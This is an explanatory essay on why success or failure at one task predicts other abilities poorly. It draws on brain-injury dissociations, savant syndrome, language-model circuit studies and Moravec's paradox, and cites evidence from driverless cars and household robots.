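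A person's failure at an easy task is very informative because it must have an unusual cause, and most such causes would affect the person's performance on many other tasks too. An adult who can't count four mugs in a picture may have poor eyesight, misunderstand the question, be ill or not be trying. Stephen Hawking's inability to speak was not evidence of low intelligence, because everyone knew what caused it and knew that the cause did not affect his thinking.

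An AI that succeeds at a hard task has no such background of shared skills. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes describing AI systems by 14 abilities and allows that a system may have some without the others.

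## What do brain injuries and savant skills show about human competence?

Nearly all adults share a large set of basic skills, which is why a person's failure at an easy task is so informative. A brain injury can remove one of those skills and leave most of the others. Such cases help show whether one ability depends on another or the two just usually occur together. Savants, who have an outstanding skill alongside a disability, raise the same question.

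### Single and double dissociations

A patient shows a single dissociation if they fail at one task but still do another normally. The failed task may simply be harder, so a single dissociation doesn't prove that the brain handles the two tasks separately. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, because running puts more strain on the same knee.

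A *double dissociation* needs two patients, one who loses ability A but keeps B, and another who loses B but keeps A. According to the philosopher Martin Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010), the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955. It is stronger evidence than a single patient's results. If the tasks testing A and B both depended on a single capacity, and losing more of it never improved anyone's performance, the patient with more of it left would do at least as well as the other on both tasks, however hard they were. So if each patient clearly outperforms the other on one task, the results cannot be explained by a difference in difficulty, or by a test model that gives each person a single ability score.

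Two patients can each be better at a different task even when the same brain system is damaged in both. Suppose that picture naming survives moderate damage to that system but collapses when the damage is severe, while list learning declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95% on naming and 60% on learning, and a severely injured one 5% and 20%. They have opposite strengths, but the mildly injured patient scores higher on both tasks, so damage to one system could explain all four scores. Davies credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with pointing out this problem.

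### Two patients with opposite memory problems

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of each temporal lobe, probably including most of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The man, whom researchers called H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that during tests in April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953. He once ate lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner and half an hour later did not remember eating.

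H.M.'s general intelligence survived. He scored 112 on an IQ test, up from 104 before the operation, but only 67 on a memory scale on which 100 is average. Someone who knew only about the lunch would have badly underestimated his reasoning, and someone who knew only his IQ would have trusted him to find his way home alone, which he could not reliably do.

H.M.'s case alone does not show that long-term memory is separate from short-term memory, since forming a lasting memory could just be harder than holding one briefly. But Davies pairs him with K.F., a man with a severe head injury who had the opposite problem. H.M. could repeat six digits in order, while K.F. could recall only the first of two. On a test of learning pairs of words, K.F. performed normally, while H.M. learned none of the hard pairs and did not improve with practice.

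K.F.'s results surprised memory researchers and showed that even specialists had been wrong about which human abilities depend on which. In the leading theory of the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so a man who couldn't hold two digits in mind should not have been able to learn anything new. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Shallice about K.F., he replied that the case was "theoretically impossible".

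H.M. could also learn some new skills. In a test called mirror tracing, a person traces a star while seeing it and their hand only in a mirror, so they have to move in the opposite direction to the one that looks right. *The Nature of Amnesia* recounts Milner's finding that H.M. made fewer errors over three days, even though he didn't remember doing the test. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) later found in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned the task as well as healthy people did. H.M. kept the skill for about a year.

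Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that this does not show that skill is independent of knowledge. H.M. needed someone to explain the task each time, and they argue that he retained only more precise movement. Tennis also requires knowing what to do and when, so on their account H.M. could not have become skilled at it. They are right that most everyday skills mix both kinds of learning. Still, H.M. improved at a task without remembering that he had practised it, which few people would have predicted from talking to him.

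Later research has also complicated H.M.'s case. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that he had problems using language, although his IQ was still 112 in his early seventies.

### Seeing an object and reaching for it

Vision provides another famous pair of opposite impairments. After carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, a woman known to researchers as D.F. could no longer recognise objects by their shape. When the psychologists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner showed her a slot, she could not say which way it was tilted or turn a card to match it from a distance. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as she reached. People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the parietal lobes, can recognise and describe an object but misjudge where or how to reach for it.

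Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain uses vision in partly separate ways for recognising things and for guiding movement. Critics point out that many people with optic ataxia reach fairly accurately for what they are looking at and go wrong mainly with objects off to the side. The two kinds of patient may therefore not be exact opposites. Even so, D.F.'s case shows that a sensible test can mislead, because anyone who asked her about the slot would have expected her to miss it.

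### Arithmetic without grammar

Language seems more likely to be an ability that others depend on. Children learn number words before they learn to calculate, and 90 − 60 differs from 60 − 90 much as "the man killed the lion" differs from "the lion killed the man". In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) therefore tested three men, referred to as S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

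The men could still match many single words to pictures, but they had lost most of their grammar. When they heard or read a sentence about the man and the lion, they did no better than chance at choosing the picture that showed who had killed whom. Yet they could usually do sums in which the order of the numbers mattered:

| Percentage correct | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (guessing gives 50%) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
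| Written sentences (guessing gives 50%) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order | 100 | 88 | 93 |
| Division with the numbers in either order | 93 | 85 | 95 |
| Sums with brackets | 70 | 81 | 67 |

The men understood the structure of the sums better than their bracket scores suggest. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Only seven of the men's 52 wrong answers to such sums were of this kind. Varley and colleagues also asked them to write a number between two whole numbers, then keep writing numbers closer to one of them without reaching it. Although S.O. could not put together a sentence, he applied the same idea repeatedly, writing 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

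Other patients have lost much of their arithmetic and kept most of their language, as Baldo and Dronkers (2006) note, so this is a double dissociation. Varley and colleagues allow that a single brain system might still handle both the grammar of language and the structure of sums, and that the men's injuries might have cut words off from it but not numbers. They also accept that language may help children to learn mathematics. They claim that adults who have already learned to calculate can do so without grammar. They draw a parallel with reasoning about what other people think, for which grammar also seems to be helpful but not necessary.

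The three men were not typical, because people with aphasia often have trouble with numbers too. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* found a strong relationship between language and exact number skills after brain damage. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, some participants with aphasia did well on most number tasks, but two were severely impaired. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia who did worse than 28 healthy people on number tasks, especially calculation. Their poor language scores did not fully explain the difference.

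These results don't refute Varley and colleagues, because two abilities can fail together without depending on each other. Davies points out that a single stroke will often damage two separate systems if they are next to each other in the brain. The three men's injuries were at least three years old, however, and *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises the possibility that the brains of people like them have reorganised to calculate in a new way. In that case, the men would show that a brain can do arithmetic without grammar, but not that healthy brains normally do.

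### Do double dissociations prove that the mind has separate parts?

Many neuropsychologists have taken double dissociations as evidence of "modules", separate components of the mind that each do a particular job. Plaut (1995) raised the main objection in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, producing a double dissociation by damaging an artificial neural network that had no separate components for the two abilities.

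The network learned to read 40 words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. Plaut wanted to explain why some patients read concrete words such as "cup" better than abstract ones such as "fact", while others do the reverse. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) cites one patient who read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, and another who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. These results might suggest that the brain has a separate store for each kind of word.

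Plaut's network had no such stores, but the effect of damage still depended on its location. Breaking connections near the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while breaking connections that corrected errors in meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Bullinaria explains that the network represented concrete words by many features of meaning and abstract words by few. Concrete words therefore relied more on the error-correcting connections, and abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters.

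Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a dispute about terminology. The two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and someone could call them modules. In his own simulations, a network that spread its processing evenly produced a full double dissociation only when he carefully balanced word frequency against regularity and used two kinds of damage. He also warns that small networks can give misleading results because a single unit may act like a module.

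Malharin and colleagues nevertheless found opposite deficits after random damage to a single set of connections. They trained ten copies of a simpler network on 80 words and damaged ten versions of each to create 100 simulated patients. After damage to connections between letters and meanings, most patients were worse at abstract words, but some were worse at concrete words at every level of damage. Damage to connections within the meaning layer impaired performance only on concrete words. The simulated patients usually had some trouble with both kinds of word, so their deficits were much less selective than H.M.'s.

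Plaut's warning about studies of single patients is harder to dismiss. If random damage to the same system sometimes produces opposite results, a researcher who looks at enough patients will find both and may mistake chance differences for evidence of how the system is organized. Recovery can also produce gaps between skills that the injury alone did not cause. When Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged reading network, a small difference in how well it read different kinds of word grew into a strong dissociation. A patient may likewise relearn one skill and not another.

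However, chance is a poor explanation of H.M.'s memory loss, because Scoville and Milner found that memory suffered in every patient whose surgery had damaged the hippocampus and the tissue next to it on both sides. One patient, a doctor who had an operation similar to H.M.'s, scored 122 for IQ but 70 for memory. A woman whose operation spared the hippocampus scored 122 for IQ and 125 for memory.

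Davies replies to Plaut that a double dissociation is evidence for separate modules, not proof of them. Scientists have to weigh it, like any other data, against other possible explanations. He borrows an example from Shallice in which one patient is blind in one part of the visual field and another is blind in a neighbouring part. This is a double dissociation, but nobody thinks the brain has a separate module for each part.

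The debate about modules hardly matters for judging competence. If a person can lose one ability and keep another, having the second does not guarantee having the first, whether the abilities come from two mechanisms or from different parts of one.

### Injuries that affect many abilities

Some injuries do cause broader losses, which suggests that certain brain systems serve many tasks. Davies describes experiments on rats that the psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930. Rats forgot how to tell bright from dark only if Lashley damaged a particular visual area, but they forgot how to run a maze after large enough damage to any part of the cortex. For a complex maze, the damage had to cover more than 15% of the cortex. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of their cortex.

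Teuber suggested that any large injury to the cortex might have two effects, a specific one that depends on where the injury is and a general one that depends on how large it is. This would fit the finding that people's abilities correlate but can be separated. Lashley's results are only suggestive evidence about people, because a rat may use sight, touch and smell to run a maze, so damage in any of many places could remove something useful without affecting any general capacity.

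Early studies of people with brain injuries suggested that the hippocampus handled memory and that other regions, including the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, handled functions such as controlling thought and behaviour. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* argues that both regions contribute to tasks that psychologists used to assign to only one of them. Damage to either may therefore affect several abilities at once.

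The best-known cases also make abilities seem to separate more cleanly than they do. Bullinaria notes that the patients with the clearest dissociations become famous because their cases constrain theories the most. Patients with several overlapping problems are less useful to theorists, so they get less attention.

### Savant syndrome

In *savant syndrome*, a person with a marked cognitive or developmental disability has an outstanding skill. The best-known example is Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*. He reportedly knew thousands of books by heart but needed his father's help with everyday tasks such as dressing. He was born without the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Most people born without it have no such talent, so its absence alone does not explain his memory.

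Savant skills usually involve music, art, calendars, mathematics, or mechanical and spatial tasks, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*. The British artist Stephen Wiltshire, who is autistic, draws detailed views of cities from memory after a short helicopter flight. The pianist Derek Paravicini, who is blind and has a severe learning disability, can play many pieces after hearing them once. Most savants show their skill from early childhood.

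The same paper puts the share of autistic people with exceptional abilities at 10–30%, and the share of savants who are autistic at about half. These numbers are probably too high for skills as rare as Wiltshire's. If 1% of people are autistic, a city of a million would have between 2,000 and 6,000 savants by these estimates.

How many people have an outstanding skill depends on what counts as outstanding. The paper requires only that the skill be inconsistent with the person's general intellectual functioning, so it could include someone with a severe intellectual disability who plays the piano fairly well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, require a skill far above the average person's, which far fewer people would have.

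#### How calendar calculation works

Some savants can name the day of the week for any date over decades or even centuries. This takes less memory or arithmetic than it seems to, because the calendar is repetitive. A year can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 possible calendars.

The calendars also recur in a fixed order. An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one extra day, so each date falls one weekday later the next year, or two if a leap day comes in between. Over 28 years there are normally seven leap days, so each date shifts by 28 + 7 = 35 days, which is exactly five weeks. The 1914 calendar therefore repeated in 1942, 1970 and 1998, and 31 July was a Friday in all four years. Most century years, such as 1900, are not leap years, which interrupts the cycle, but the whole pattern repeats every 400 years.

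*Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes savants as discovering these cycles through an obsessive interest in calendars. Their mistakes could show which patterns they use. For example, someone who applied the 28-year cycle across 1900 without allowing for the missing leap day would be wrong by one day.

Savants may not be able to state any rule, however. According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information*, some learn the pattern from a small number of calendars and don't consciously calculate. They can list the years in which March starts on a Friday as quickly as they can give the weekday of a single date. According to the paper, this is a sign that they do more than memorise. The evidence is weak, though, because someone who had memorised which of the 14 possible calendars each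 year uses could also answer both kinds of question.

#### What explains savant skills?

Memory partly explains savant skills, since savants tend to have unusually good memory for material in their own field. But it can't fully explain them, because savants' memory for other things may be ordinary or poor, and because music and drawing involve more than recall.

Practice explains why the skill is so narrow. A child who spends thousands of hours on calendars will learn a lot about calendars from it but little about anything else. The mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway could also do calendar calculations, so the skill does not require a disability or an unusual kind of mind. Most people may lack it mainly because they have no reason to learn it.

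Several theories could explain why some people practise so much. One is that many autistic people notice details and look for rules, so they find regular systems such as calendars or musical scales especially interesting. Another is that the practice comes from obsessive repetition. A third is that difficulty in understanding other people leaves more time for solitary practice. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* notes that there was very little evidence to decide between the theories, and derives a different prediction from each. For example, if social difficulty were the cause, autistic savants should have weaker social skills than other autistic people. The paper on social responsiveness reports that earlier studies had tended to find the opposite, which counts against this theory.

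A few people have developed savant skills after a brain injury or disease. Some researchers infer that the damage releases abilities that the rest of the brain normally suppresses, such as access to fine detail. If they are right, ordinary people have similar abilities that they cannot use. But there are few such cases, and an injury can also change what people are interested in and how much time they have to practise.

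#### Objections to the label

Many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain. The term replaced the insulting "idiot savant" but still encourages the stereotype that autistic people have a strange gift. Most autistic people have no such gift, and some savants are not autistic. The label also does not apply to autistic people who are very good at something but have no marked cognitive disability. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not recognise savant syndrome.

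Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Joseph Straus's proposal that people should regard these skills as part of the normal variation in human ability rather than as a medical puzzle. The examples of Aitken and Conway support his proposal, at least for calendar skills. On Straus's view, a savant is someone with different interests and an uneven set of abilities, not a damaged typical person with one ability left intact.

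Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that savants challenge the assumption that people who are very good at one thing tend to be good at others. This goes too far, because the positive correlations between mental tests describe a tendency across many people, and a few exceptions are compatible with it. Savants and patients such as H.M. disprove only the stronger claim that human abilities must go together.

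The exceptions are too rare to matter much when judging a stranger. If a woman can't remember eating lunch half an hour ago, it is still reasonable to worry about her mind in general. But we can't be certain that a machine can do an easy task because it can do a hard one, or that it can't do a hard task because it fails at an easy one. Neither inference always holds even among people, who share a species and much of their upbringing.

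### From aphasia to language models

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) applied the separation of language and thought to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguished "formal" competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from "functional" competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowing facts, following a story and understanding other people.

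Mahowald and colleagues argued that the language models of the time had largely mastered the formal side of language but were unreliable on the functional side. Fluent writing usually comes from someone who can think, so readers may assume that a fluent machine can think too. People with aphasia show that language and thought can separate. According to the summary of the argument in *Large Language Models* (2023), some people with aphasia can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what others are thinking. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that early language models had roughly the opposite profile, with good language and patchy thought. They also proposed that a model might need separate mechanisms for the two, as they believed people have, to use language as people do.

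*Large Language Models* replies that the distinction is useful whether or not the claim about the brain is correct. Separating these issues is sensible because some neuroscientists dispute the claim. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite critics who think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that formal and functional language can be separated at all.

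Hanna and colleagues then looked for the separation inside five language models. Researchers can damage a model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain, and as often as they like. For each of ten tasks, five formal and five functional, the team looked for a "circuit", a small part of the model that can do the task by itself. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". To test a circuit, they ran the model on this phrase but replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was enough for the task.

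The results were mixed. Circuits for formal tasks shared few components with circuits for functional tasks, as Mahowald and colleagues might have hoped. But the formal circuits also shared few components with one another, so the models had no single language system like the one these researchers describe in the brain. Still, a circuit for one formal task could do other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests that the formal circuits have something in common.

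The claim that language models are good at language but poor at thought has become outdated faster. Hanna and colleagues noted in 2025 that further training had markedly improved the models' reasoning, although the models had not been designed with a separate system for language. Fluent writing is still poor evidence that a model can reason, but the aphasia comparison gave no reason to expect models to stay bad at reasoning.

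## Are tasks that are hard for people easy for machines?

Some are, but many tasks are hard for both people and machines, or easy for both. *Moravec's paradox* is the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

People use the name for two different claims. The strong claim is that difficulty is reversed, so machines should master scientific research before housework. If that were exactly true, human difficulty would be an excellent guide to machine difficulty, because the hardest tasks for people would be the easiest for machines. The weak claim is that human difficulty is a poor guide in either direction. The evidence up to late 2026 fits the weak claim much better.

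### Checkers, calculus and building blocks

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes machines that were good at reasoning but poor at seeing and handling objects. By 1965, computer programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later, when Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that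 played chess as well as the top 100 human players, as long as someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complicated and unreliable.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, worked with Seymour Papert on an early block-building robot at MIT. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, part of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that the robot needed hundreds of small programs. It even needed a way to avoid taking blocks out of the tower it was building to reuse them higher up, which no child needs to be told. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

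Minsky explained the gap by the variety of knowledge each task requires. In *Uncommon Sense*, another part of the book, he pointed out that a 1956 logic program and a 1961 calculus program each contained only about a hundred facts, most of them similar to one another. A child building a house of blocks must know about shapes, colours, space, time, support and balance, and each kind of knowledge needs its own skills. On this view, programmers could imitate experts because expert knowledge is uniform, and it doesn't matter how recently people evolved the ability to acquire it.

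The roboticist Rodney Brooks blamed early AI researchers' idea of intelligence. He later wrote that they had equated it with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and had not counted things a four-year-old does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. So in the 1980s he began to build robots that could only sense and act.

### Why evolution might make easy skills hard to copy

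Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving.
2. Natural selection therefore devoted large parts of the brain to these skills and made them very efficient.
3. Nearly everyone has these skills and uses them without conscious effort, so they seem easy.
4. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it. It seems hard because people are bad at it.
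5. A machine that sees or moves as well as a person has to match an excellent system. A machine that plays chess as well as a person only has to match a mediocre one.

Moravec compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the retina's job. He concluded that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about as good in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

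His forecasts suggest that he was wrong about what held robots back. He expected robots able to do a billion calculations per second to start cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Computers passed that speed long ago, but robots still can't do such work reliably, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle. He also listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s, although they later produced the biggest advances in computer vision. He did better on reasoning, where he expected programs to be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, around 2031.

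### Erdil's version

How long ago a skill evolved doesn't by itself explain how hard it is for machines. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024), then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil proposes that a skill will be hard to automate if it is old enough for natural selection to have had time to work on it, and if doing it better greatly helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because being good at it is little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

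Evolution can't have stored these skills in the brain ready-made. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Natural selection could shape only the brain's general structure and learning methods, so each person has to learn the rest from experience. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data. Erdil infers that where people still do better, they must have better learning methods, and that such methods most likely exist for the skills that evolution optimized most.

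He also suggests identifying those skills by how little people vary in them, since long and strong selection should leave people with similar levels of ability. People tend to think a task is easy if nearly everyone does it about equally well. So the bigger the gap between an average person and the best, after the same amount of training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task. He expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, novels, music and much of senior management, and car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their work for longer.

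One reader of Erdil's essay replied that walking only seems easy because nobody remembers learning it, and that physical ability also varies enormously, as Olympic gymnasts show. Another defended Erdil by comparing marathons with chess. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk it in nine. But an ordinary player with 4.5 times as much thinking time as a chess champion would still lose. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because running times and chess results have no common unit. Whether people differ more at one or the other depends partly on the choice of measure.

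### Has anyone tested the paradox?

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* on the website AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two difficulties against each other. Instead, he says, people remember the tasks that AI researchers find interesting.

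| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football, doing the laundry |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers, searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices |

Tasks that are easy for both people and machines don't interest researchers because programmers solve them every day. Tasks that are hard for both get little attention because nobody is making progress on them. Football, which is easy for people but hard for machines, is interesting because people prove that it is possible. Web search, which is hard for people but easy for machines, is interesting because it makes people more productive. If researchers mostly discuss these last two kinds of task, whatever is hard for people will seem easy for machines, and vice versa.

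A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. Human difficulty is then a good guide to machine difficulty, with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that people discuss all 20 of the surprising tasks, which are easy for only one group, but only one in 20 of the rest. They will discuss 12 tasks that are easy for people, and 10 of those will be hard for machines. Among the 24 tasks they discuss, the correlation is −0.67.

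This shows that selective attention could produce the paradox, not that it did. A fair sample of tasks may also be impossible, because there is no natural way to count them. "Doing the laundry" could be one task or 50. A test would make more sense for a defined set, such as all the tasks in one job. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems were such a set. ChatGPT 3.5's results on them support the weak claim and count against a reversal, but only for one old model in one subject.

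The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes the same argument as Narayanan and adds that the popular version of the paradox goes further than Moravec did. Moravec compared a few kinds of skill and did not say that everything hard for people is easy for machines. Narayanan's point about sampling is therefore stronger against the popular version than against the original.

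A comment below the post suggests that human difficulty could be a good guide to machine difficulty when comparing problems of the same kind, but useless when comparing problems of different kinds. Each kind of task may have its own scale of difficulty, and human ability may cover only a small part of it. Most people can keep track of three symbols in their heads but struggle with 30, which makes little difference for a computer. In recognising objects, even what people find easy may be far up the scale.

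The strong claim can also mislead people about their own prospects, since it implies that the strengths of people and machines will stay complementary. Another comment points out that in chess, a person and a program together could beat the best program for only a short period.

#### The choice of tools

The idea was already familiar before Moravec's book. Newell (1983), another founder of AI research, had called it a "myth". He traced it to a split between two groups of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. One group wrote programs that manipulated symbols to play games, solve puzzles and prove theorems. The other used networks and continuous signals to recognise letters, speech and images. Each group chose the tasks that suited its tools. The first group also thought recognition was intellectually shallow, so its difficulty seemed paradoxical.

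If Newell is right, early researchers had partly discovered which tasks were hard for symbolic programs, rather than for machines in general. Later events support him. Narayanan points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but people stopped citing it after about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind this breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared.

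Vision also fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. Erdil says programs matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s. No chatbot could yet hold a fluent conversation then, although vision is far older than language. Machines still make some odd visual mistakes, such as miscounting steaming mugs, but vision no longer looks like one of the last skills they will master.

### Driverless cars

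Driving requires perception and quick movement, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be hard for a machine and easy for a person. Most adults can learn to drive in a few months. The driverless taxi company Waymo started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, according to Narayanan, and took much of that time to launch a commercial service.

According to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet the same month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

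A person who drove around a police car into a building site would probably be drunk or reckless, and other drivers would be right to expect a crash. The same mistake by a Waymo car wouldn't justify that expectation, because Waymo's cars are safer than most drivers on an ordinary street. But their very good crash record doesn't show that they will understand an unusual road closure.

Some apparent failures of driving have other causes. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when stationary Waymos blocked many intersections. Human drivers treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Waymo said its cars could do this too and got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm the decision. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. This was as much a problem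 of staffing and cautious design as of ability. Brooks also notes that Waymo pays people about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. The cars drive better than most people but weren't built with a way to shut their own doors.

### Robots on the track and in the home

In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University reports that a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. Fung also says that no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish, from sorting the clothes and loading the machine to hanging, folding and ironing.

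Running is one of our oldest skills, and better runners were presumably more likely to catch prey and escape predators, so it meets both of Erdil's conditions. Coordinating many joints at high speed without falling over is a greater achievement for a robot than the speed itself, since cars have outrun people for more than a century and motors can be stronger than muscles. Fung explains that laundry is still harder because the track is predictable and the finish line doesn't move, whereas a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape as soon as the robot picks it up.

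Household robots have nevertheless improved quickly. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results that the California company Figure published in September. Its humanoid robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had not seen before, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. When they used a model that Figure had trained without its data on human behaviour, they completed the whole task in only 9% of trials.

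Other companies have moved from demonstrations to trials. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that 100 household robots from the company GigaAI had entered home testing in China by June. In a model apartment in Wuhan, one of them took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, heat fried chicken in a microwave and serve it. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service.

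Roboticists disagree about the remaining obstacle. Brooks thinks it is the hands, and predicts that robots in practical use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with people after 2036. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues instead that the biggest challenge is doing even a simple task in a new place or with new objects. Figure's results favour the second view for simple chores. If both models ran on the same robots, the hands were good enough for most of the tasks and the extra data accounted for the difference in results. But chores with towels and beds don't require much precision, and Brooks could still be right about work like plumbing or surgery.

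Narayanan warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robotics, because they assume a hard problem will stay hard. A success rate of 56% is still far below what a household would accept from a human cleaner. But someone who saw only the 9% could easily have concluded useful robots were decades away.

### Does evolutionary age matter more than feedback?

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec had praised 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. According to Narayanan, such programs worked only in closed domains, where someone had specified all the rules, and broke down elsewhere because they lacked common sense. Moravec knew about this weakness and observed that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. But if reasoning about the real world needs common sense, and common sense is hard for machines,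 then reasoning about the real world is hard for them too.

Narayanan suggests that progress may depend on feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately. A program can also write millions of legal arguments, but there is no quick and accurate way to check which ones are good. He regards "superhuman AI reasoning" as a myth, and thinks the limits on human reasoning in open domains also limit AI.

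The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that view, at least in mathematics, even though an expert guided the AI. Narayanan could reply that mathematics is a closed domain, like chess, since the rules of proof are fixed and the program Lean can check every step. But mathematics would be a large exception, because research mathematicians also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and there are no rules for that.

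His suggestion about feedback is more plausible than his conclusion. Mathematicians have always been able to check proofs, so checking alone can't explain why AI helped where they had failed. But a machine can make far more attempts than a person and learn from each result, so it benefits more when checking is easy.

Evolutionary age and cheap checking often lead to the same prediction, but not always:

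| | A computer can check the result cheaply | Checking takes people or real-world trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent skill** | Proving theorems, playing chess | Arguing a legal case, running a company |
| **Old skill** | Balancing and running | Handling soft objects in an unfamiliar home |

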